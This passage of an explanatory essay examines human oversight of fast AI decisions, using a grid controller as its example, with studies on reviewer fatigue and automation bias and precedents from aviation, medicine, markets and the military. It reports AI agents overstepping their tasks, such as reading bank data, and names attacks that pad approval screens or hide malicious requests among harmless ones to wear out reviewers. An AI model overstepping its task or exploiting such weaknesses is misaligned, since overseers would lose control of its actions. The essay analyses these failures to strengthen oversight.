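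Standing approval mainly gives up human judgement about the particular case, such as whether these customers should lose power at this moment. The reviewer has to imagine situations in advance, and will miss some. A mistake in one certificate affects at most 236 decisions, while a mistake in an eight-hour approval can affect about 1,220 certificates and 288,000 decisions. This is a reason to set the limits tighter than a person would if they could watch each case.

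People may also be reluctant to commit themselves in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help plan a trip's budget. One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on actions that a model referred to them. The third wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

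The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent came back to ask. They blocked 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for people who decided every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. Most of the actions they failed to block were ones the agent had asked about. People approved 133 of those 199 actions, while rules that had already settled the matter blocked 31 of the other 46.

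The comparison between settled and postponed decisions is loosely controlled, because each person chose which rules to settle and Yan added some people to the third group without random assignment. Even so, the result suggests that a standing approval should set actual limits. An instruction to "ask me first" doesn't set one, and it wouldn't work on the grid because the answer would come too late.

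### Which cases go to a person

A case can be referred to a person because of a high score for possible damage, a veto, a failed quorum, conflicting evidence, or a situation outside the standing approval. The controller cannot wait for the answer. If the validators cannot agree whether circuit 9 supplies a clinic, they leave it out of the certificate, and the controller works with the other nine circuits while a person checks. The person's decision then applies to later certificates. If a dispute affects the whole certificate, the controller must use its fallback in the meantime.

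The operator also has to decide how much uncertainty justifies a review. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, an October 2026 study, illustrates this choice with kidney transplants. Transplant organisations in the United States offer a donated kidney to patients in a set order. If many patients' doctors refuse a kidney, it may deteriorate before anyone accepts it, so staff sometimes offer it out of order, which is unfair to the patients they pass over. The study's models estimate the probability p that somebody accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers.

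The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the usual order and 0.5 to moving an easily placed one out of it. If p is the probability that the kidney is easily placed, the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5p for leaving it, so keeping the order is better when p is above two-thirds. Each of two models gives a range for p and certifies an action only if the whole range is on one side of two-thirds. A range from 0.92 to 0.94 certifies the usual order, but a range from 0.49 to 0.71 certifies neither action because it includes two-thirds.

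The researchers applied two rules to 21,574 kidneys that the models had not seen:

| Rule | Decided by the models | Sent to review | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models must certify the same action | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0.1348 |
| One model is enough if the other certifies nothing | 93.5% | 6.5% | 0.1426 |

The looser rule requires 3,060 fewer reviews, but its additional errors are equivalent to keeping about 167 hard-to-place kidneys in the usual order by mistake. The stricter rule therefore avoids the equivalent of one such mistake for about every 18 extra reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a review takes and what else the reviewers could do with the time.

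However, a third, more complex model, XGBoost, stood in for human reviewers, so the figures don't measure how well doctors would decide the difficult cases. When XGBoost decided every kidney alone, the average cost was 0.1307, lower than under either rule. The advantage of the two simpler models is that doctors can read their rules. Even where both simpler models certified the same action, about 15% of the decisions were wrong, because a range for a group of similar kidneys does not determine what happens to one of them.

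The same percentages would be too high for the grid. If the validators sent 20.6% of 153 certificates an hour to a person, each controller would need more than one full-time reviewer. One reviewer could serve two controllers at 6.5%, and 13 at 1%.

### Asking a person about part of a case

A reviewer need not judge the whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts to send to a person when an AI model has already assessed all of them. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking about one part is:

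value = (effect on the outcome)² × variation in human judgement that the AI's assessment does not explain

Suppose a grid operator is considering sending two questions to a person. The value of asking each one is its effect squared times the unexplained variation. "Is the meter's reading plausible?" has an effect of 2 and an unexplained variation of 0.1, which gives 0.4. "Would this disconnection endanger anyone?" has an effect of 1 and an unexplained variation of 0.9, which gives 0.9. The second question is the better use of the person's time, although the first has twice the effect.

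If a model always underestimates the danger by the same amount, software can add the difference, so a large gap between the AI's estimate and a person's is not in itself a reason for human review. A person is more useful where the model gives nearly the same answer every time but the true answer varies.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. Human judgements on only three aspects, combined with AI assessments of all ten, predicted a paper's average score about as well as human judgements on all ten. Rules that sent human reviewers the aspects on which they and the AI disagreed most did substantially worse.

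This does not mean that reviewers could do 30% of the work with the same result, because a language model extracted the "human" judgements from full reviews that people had already written. A person who looks at only three aspects might judge them differently. The rule also picked the same three aspects for every paper, so in this test it amounted to a better fixed checklist. Such a checklist would still be useful for the grid, where an operator could learn from past cases which questions are worth a person's time.

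### Auditing a sample afterwards

An audit has no deadline, so the auditor can compare a certificate with what happened later. The auditor can check whether the flow stayed below 100 MW and whether the disconnected circuits supplied the customers listed in the records.

The sample for human review has to include certificates that no validator flagged. If people look only at flagged cases, they will never see an error that all the validators share. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food-assistance payments in the United States. When people reviewed only flagged cases, reducing the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 100% to 60% lowered the number of jurisdictions that reached their target from 21 to 17. When people also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases, the same change lowered the number from 27 to 25. The rates at which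 people corrected errors were assumptions, so the simulation mainly illustrates the logic.

Random samples find common errors quickly and rare ones slowly. If 1% of certificates are faulty and the auditor recognises every fault, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is:

chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Auditing a sample of 40 certificates takes two hours at three minutes each and has a 33% chance of catching a fault that affects one certificate in 100. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 certificates, or 15 hours of work, and about 500 if the auditor recognises only 60% of faults. Sampling will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one certificate in 100,000, so the operator should also audit every actual disconnection, since these are few and matter most.

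### How often reviewers catch errors

All these calculations depend on how well people spot a machine's mistakes. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action had only 18 decisions to make, so they had little reason to be tired. They still let through 40% of the actions that went too far, or about a third if we exclude a harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone approved. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, close to the ten-second glance that would fit the grid certificate.

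Experts can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The suggestions for 12 mammograms were deliberately wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Researchers call this tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it automation bias.

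*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found a much smaller effect. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the experts' errors larger.

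The two results are closer than they look, because the 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The order of events may also explain part of the difference. The pathology experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's, while the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion with the image. If the order did matter, reviewers should record their own view before they see the validators' verdict.

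Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. An approval screen where "yes" takes one click and "no" requires a written reason therefore pushes people towards approval.

A person working with a model does not always do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors who used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did not automatically do better than GPT-4 by itself. Newer models make fewer errors, but reviewers may trust them more.

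### The case that review becomes rubber-stamping

Critics of human approval argue that people stop reading approval requests when they are frequent and nearly all harmless. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over the weeks, approving familiar prompts out of habit and sometimes skipping review altogether because of a deadline. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information to decide. These counts don't measure how often review fails, because cases where it works aren't reported.

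Better evidence that haste changes decisions comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Overload can also be hard to notice, because overloaded reviewers report fewer faults. Suppose 20 of 1,000 certificates are faulty. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of them will report 16, but if overload cuts the catch rate to 20%, they will report only four and miss 16. A manager who counts only the reported faults will conclude that the system has become safer.

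Turan (2026) models the effect of fatigue in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity, and then gets worse with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to be hard to judge. A program scored each action and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. Sending all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though the program then approved some dangerous actions without review. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 39% and 22%.

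An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious request among harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer approved the malicious request 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that sent only 26% of routine actions to the reviewer resisted the attack until the attacker had made about 100 harmless requests.

Turan points out that the central result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and calls for a study with real people. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the direction of the result is plausible. That gives the grid operator a reason to reserve human attention for the few cases where it can change the outcome.

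### Better questions, more time and the power to refuse

Defenders of human review reply that it fails when organisations use it badly. They argue that a reviewer with a clear question, enough time and real authority to say no will do more than click "approve". The evidence supports some parts of this argument more than others.

Clear questions have the best support. Some approval screens are useless however hard the reviewer concentrates, because the text on them comes from the model or from a web page that an attacker controls. In an attack called "Lies-in-the-Loop", the attacker pads the request with harmless text until the dangerous part is out of view. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for AI agents that operate a web browser, described in *The Verifiable Action Card*:

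1. The browser reads the real pending action, such as the recipient and the amount, from the form that it is about to submit.
2. It marks whether these details came from the user's instruction or from the web page.
3. It displays both in its own frame, which the page cannot alter, and refuses the action unless the user approves.
4. Just before acting, it confirms that the action is still the approved one.

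They tested the card with five models on 24 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 68 to 100% of attempts without the card, depending on the model, and in none with it. The card blocked no legitimate actions, and the agents using it completed 78% of their legitimate tasks. But they replaced the user with a program that always judged the card correctly, so the test shows that the card contains the information a person needs, but not whether a tired person would read it.

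*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied real reviewers checking whether court claims against defendants who had not responded met each legal requirement. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents were more accurate and, on most requirements, 24 to 34% faster. The researchers scored both groups requirement by requirement, so the gain is stronger evidence for pointing reviewers to the documents than for using smaller questions alone.

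Explanations are less reliable than citations. *AI Consilium* reports an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though some explanations contained errors.

Choosing what to review may matter more than the screen. In the kidney study, the models' decisions came from 113 readable rules, so doctors could examine those rules instead of 21,574 kidneys. As a demonstration, an AI agent compared each rule with published research. It recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight would have moved kidneys out of the usual order because the donor had an acute kidney injury, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do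 well. The models had learned an outdated practice from past decisions, so checking individual kidneys against those decisions would not have revealed the problem. Doctors have not yet confirmed the agent's recommendations.

The patent research suggests that taking time away makes review worse, but removing time pressure did not make the pathology experts any less likely to give up a correct judgement. The authority to refuse is not enough either. People in Yan's experiment could refuse any action that the system asked them about, but most still approved some that they should have questioned. Authority probably matters more at work, where a refusal may delay a colleague or cost the company money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do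 the work without AI. The last suggestion addresses a measured loss of skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of working with it.

The reply is therefore stronger for standing approvals and audits, where a person can examine a few rules or cases without a deadline. The critics seem mostly right about long streams of individual approvals. None of these experiments had people review machine-issued certificates for a full shift, so they don't give operators a figure for how many errors their own reviewers would miss.

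The grid operator can measure how often its reviewers catch faulty requests. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) write in *VITAL*, a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, that human review is a safeguard that needs its own validation, and that an organisation should assess a system's danger before giving any credit for review. The operator could plant 50 faulty requests among the real ones over several weeks and block them from taking effect. If the reviewers catch 30, their success rate is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points.

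The share of planted unsafe requests that a reviewer catches shows how much the review is worth. He and Yu's validator panel approved 0.3% of unsafe requests. A reviewer who catches 60% of those would cut the rate to 0.12%, and one who catches 20% would cut it to 0.24%. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because requests that get past a whole panel are likely to be harder to recognise than the ones an operator plants.

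## How aviation, medicine, markets and the military approve in advance

US stockbrokers already work much as the grid operator would. People set trading limits in advance, and software tests every order against them before it reaches an exchange. Aviation, medicine and the military mostly approve whole systems without requiring a separate test of each action. Their rules are more useful for deciding which changes should end an approval.

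| Field | What the approval covers | How long it lasts | Who reviews | What ends it | Test before each action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software tools | A tool, for use on one aircraft system | Until a relevant change | The company using the tool, then the aviation authority | A change to the tool or its surroundings, unless analysis shows that the old evidence still holds | No |
| Medical AI in the US | A device and a list of planned changes | Until a change outside the plan | The medicines regulator | A significant change that the plan does not cover | No |
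| High-risk AI in the EU | A system | Up to four or five years if an outside body certifies it | The provider or an outside body | A substantial modification | Only for remote biometric identification |
| US stock trading | Limits for each customer and for the broker | Until the broker changes them, with a review at least once a year | The broker's staff and chief executive | Nothing automatic | Yes, by software |
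| US autonomous weapons | A weapon and its intended use | Until a substantial change | Senior defence officials, twice | New algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures | Only for weapons whose operator selects the targets |

### Aviation: qualifying a tool for one job

Aircraft makers use software tools to write and check aircraft code. If a tool takes over a check that engineers would otherwise make, a fault in the tool may let an error through. The maker must first "qualify" such a tool by showing that it is at least as dependable as the work it replaces. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-330, the 2011 standard for qualifying tools, as one way to meet its rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

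DO-330 has five levels of strictness. A tool that generates code for the most critical software, whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, must meet level 1, the strictest. A tool that only checks whether code follows a style standard needs level 5. The level also depends on which checks engineers skip because of the tool. If a clean result lets them skip a second kind of check, a checking tool for highly critical software must meet level 4 instead of 5. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the standard, that aviation relies on several checks in a row and that such a tool removes one. A grid certificate removes the vote from 236 decisions, so by the same reasoning the programs behind it need stricter testing than a tool whose output people review later.

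A qualification has no end date. What the company must do depends on what has changed:

1. If the tool, its task and its surroundings are the same, and the new use needs no higher level, the company can reuse the tool without further work.
2. If only the surroundings change, for example because of a new workstation, the company must show that the developer's test conditions still represent the conditions of use. It must also review its own checks of the tool there.
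3. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis must identify which parts to verify again.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, interprets these rules strictly, so that after a change the earlier approval does not count until the applicant shows that it still applies. Pothon puts more emphasis on limiting the new work to what the change affects. A grid operator could combine the two by suspending a certificate as soon as the model's fingerprint changes, then using an impact analysis to decide how much checking to repeat. The broker from He and Yu takes only the first step.

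A qualification also applies to only one aircraft system. A company using the same tool on another system must justify it again, although it can reuse much of the evidence. Similarly, a certificate from one substation should not be valid at another, because the lines there have different limits.

The closest match to the grid design is an arrangement in which a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one. According to Pothon, the checker must cover everything that could be wrong with the output, the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker, and no single error may affect both. Companies can meet the last condition by using separate teams or different methods, and by looking for program libraries that the two tools share. Zhou and colleagues' scheme for household batteries has the same structure, with a trusted verifier testing an untrusted model's plan. Aviation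 is good evidence that a strict regulator can accept this structure, but it doesn't show whether the checking can be done in 100 milliseconds, because these tools run during software development, when nobody needs an answer that quickly.

A good record can also justify more trust in a tool. Suppose a company qualifies a checking tool at level 5 and keeps running its other checks. If one of these never finds an error that the tool missed, the company may propose dropping that check and use the record as part of the case for level 4. The same reasoning supports lengthening standing approvals as audits accumulate, but in both cases a good record is weak evidence that rare faults are absent.

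Aviation's methods fit the checker better than the AI model. They require engineers to trace all code to a written requirement, which no one can do for the weights of a neural network. Zietsman reports that European aviation bodies have acknowledged the problem and that ED-324, an aviation standard for AI, had a target date of December 2026. Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to the written instructions that govern an AI system. Under this proposal, the instructions should state when they expire and how anyone can verify that the system follows them. This would suit a standing approval, which is also a fixed document, but it would not show that the model follows the instructions.

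### Medicine: approving changes before they happen

Manufacturers of medical AI want to retrain their models as new data arrive. If every new version needed its own application, patients might have to wait months for an improvement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three things:

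- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make each planned change without another application.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version to hospitals, provided that version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that also looks for tumours would be outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new application.

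A plan of this kind would also help the grid operator, because every retraining makes a certificate stale if the certificate depends on the model's behaviour. The validators could agree in advance that the operator may retrain the model on new load data, and specify the test that each version must pass. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes something similar for AI agents, and the FDA's plans show that a regulator can make the idea work in law. But a manufacturer that tries many versions against the same 95% test will eventually pass by luck, so the plan has to limit attempts or require fresh test data.

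Medicine offers less support for certifying individual actions. The FDA reviews the device and the plan, but not the patient's scan. A doctor may review the scan, but then the doctor, not the advance approval, provides the check on the individual case.

The FDA also tried to approve companies through its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. The program was meant to let companies with a proven record of careful development release new software after a shorter review. In its final report, published in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it could not adopt this approach unless Congress changed the law. The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether a company's good practices predict safe products, but it shows that an agency may need new legislation before it can replace product reviews with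 company reviews.

### The EU's AI Act: certificates that last for years

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. The grid controller would probably count if it operated in the EU. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

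Under Article 44, a certificate from an outside assessor can last at most five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and four years for the Act's own list of high-risk uses. The assessor can renew the certificate after a new assessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. Four years is about five million times as long as the grid certificate's 24 seconds, which is reasonable because the EU certificate concerns the design of a system and the grid certificate concerns the load on a line. But these limits would not apply to the grid controller, because providers of AI for electricity supply carry out the assessment themselves and no outside body issues a certificate.

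Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. For a system that continues to learn after its release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. The EU's approach is thus nearly the same as the FDA's, since both decide beforehand which changes an approval will cover.

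Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For most systems, a person does not have to approve every decision. A grid operator could meet the requirement with standing approvals, a clear display and a way to switch the controller to its fallback, but someone would have to show that a person can use these controls in time to affect the outcome.

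The exception is a system that uses faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule through other laws for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. People approve each action in real time, which is possible because an identification, unlike the grid controller's decisions, can wait a few minutes.

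The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as the grid controller, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### Markets: human limits on every order

The strongest precedent for the grid design is Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no check on the way. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

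Under the rule, the broker's staff set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for the broker's own trading. Software then tests each order before it goes to the exchange. It rejects an order that would exceed a limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like an accidental duplicate. For example, it might stop an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from somebody who meant to order 2,000 shares at $2. The rule therefore combines a standing approval by people with a fast automatic test of each order, in markets where orders travel in milliseconds or less.

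Several details address problems that the grid operator also has to solve. The software counts an order against the limit when the broker sends it, before anyone accepts it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger likewise reserves part of a limit before an agent acts. Because many orders never lead to a trade, the SEC lets brokers count orders at less than full value, but brokers have to keep checking that their estimates are accurate. If the estimates are too low, the total can exceed the limit.

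The rule also allows a limit to be divided among systems that cannot communicate. A broker with a $1 million limit for a customer who trades on five exchanges may allow $200,000 on each. If the customer uses nothing on four of them, the fifth limit must still stay at $200,000, because the software there must treat the other four limits as fully used. Reserving 10 MW in advance for each of two grid controllers works the same way.

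The broker must keep control of the limits. A customer can add stricter limits, but it cannot supply the software that enforces the broker's limits, because it would then be policing itself. For the same reason, the AI model that proposes the disconnections should not control the grid's use-time check.

The limits have no expiry date. The broker must keep them under review and adjust them when a customer's business changes. At least once a year, it must also examine whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule's main weakness as a model for certificates is that no change ends an approval automatically.

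Markets are also an easier case than the grid, because rejecting an order usually results in nothing worse than a missed trade. The precedent therefore supports human-set limits and automatic tests, but it doesn't help with designing a fallback.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error through nine years of changes.

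The program split large orders into small ones. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once the market had filled the original order. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012, they installed new software that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

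When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven good servers, which made things worse because the signal switched on Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

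A version check on every server would probably have prevented the loss. If each server had needed a certificate tied to the exact software it was running, the eighth would have failed the check before sending any orders. Checking one server and assuming the others matched would not have been enough.

Besides the old software, Knight had controls that were inadequate even for software that worked. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. Knight relied on staff watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, an average increase in its position of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the program within about a second, whatever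 had caused the error.

The yearly review did not help either. Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order program itself failed. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule requires a statement that the controls do comply. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). Some firms still fall short. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists firms that let an exchange set their limits or failed to document the annual review. A signature on a standing approval therefore gives little assurance unless someone also tests that the limits can stop an action, for instance by sending the grid controller a request for 25 MW and confirming that it refuses.

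### The military: limits on time and area

The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban such weapons. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which depend on the weapon and the situation. It does not require a person to approve each attack, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy.

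Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces may use them. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed too much for the earlier review to cover it. Even with unchanged code, a weapon reviewed for use at sea would need a new review before the military could use it in a city. A grid model that is moved to a different network should also need a new review.

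The directive's rule for individual attacks comes close to a validity window. A weapon must complete an attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get the operator's input before continuing. The directive gives no figures for either limit. The grid controller could not rely on operator input, because it has no time to wait for a response.

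Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise them, and they may target only objects, such as incoming missiles. These weapons resemble the grid controller most closely, because people approve the system beforehand and it then acts faster than they could. The exemption keeps the scope narrow, but some of the fastest decisions receive less senior scrutiny as a result. A grid operator should copy the narrow scope but still require the full review.

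Operators do approve single actions by weapons that the directive calls semi-autonomous, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how such an approval can go stale. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original group.

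Limits on time and area belong together because the area a target could be in grows as the information ages. Suppose a tank can travel at 30 kilometres an hour. After 20 minutes it may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the aircraft saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 10 minutes the area is about 79 square kilometres. Halving the age of the information therefore cuts the area by three-quarters, and with it the number of other vehicles that the drones could mistake for the target.

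According to Just Security, a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported what was probably the same order on 8 June 2026, which would put the deadline in early September. The update could alter any of these rules.

The International Committee of the Red Cross called for firmer limits in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It urged governments to ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it recommended legal limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can still make a judgement about a specific attack. It also recommended using them only where no civilians are present and under the supervision of people who can intervene and switch them off. The position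 supports the principle behind a validity window, that an approval should not outlast the approver's knowledge of the situation. However, it is a proposal for new law and sets no specific time limit.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In 2026, during the US-Israeli war that began on 28 February, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. The strike raised the question of what happens when an approval rests on old information. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) described press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

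The cause remains in dispute. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helps identify targets. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said that a person makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

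If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, human approval did not protect against it. A reviewer who sees only the same old record cannot correct it, and a long list of targets leaves little time to look further. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. That average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and may have prepared the list long before. A validity window that began at the latest observation of each site, rather than at approval, would have required a new look at any site whose information was too old.
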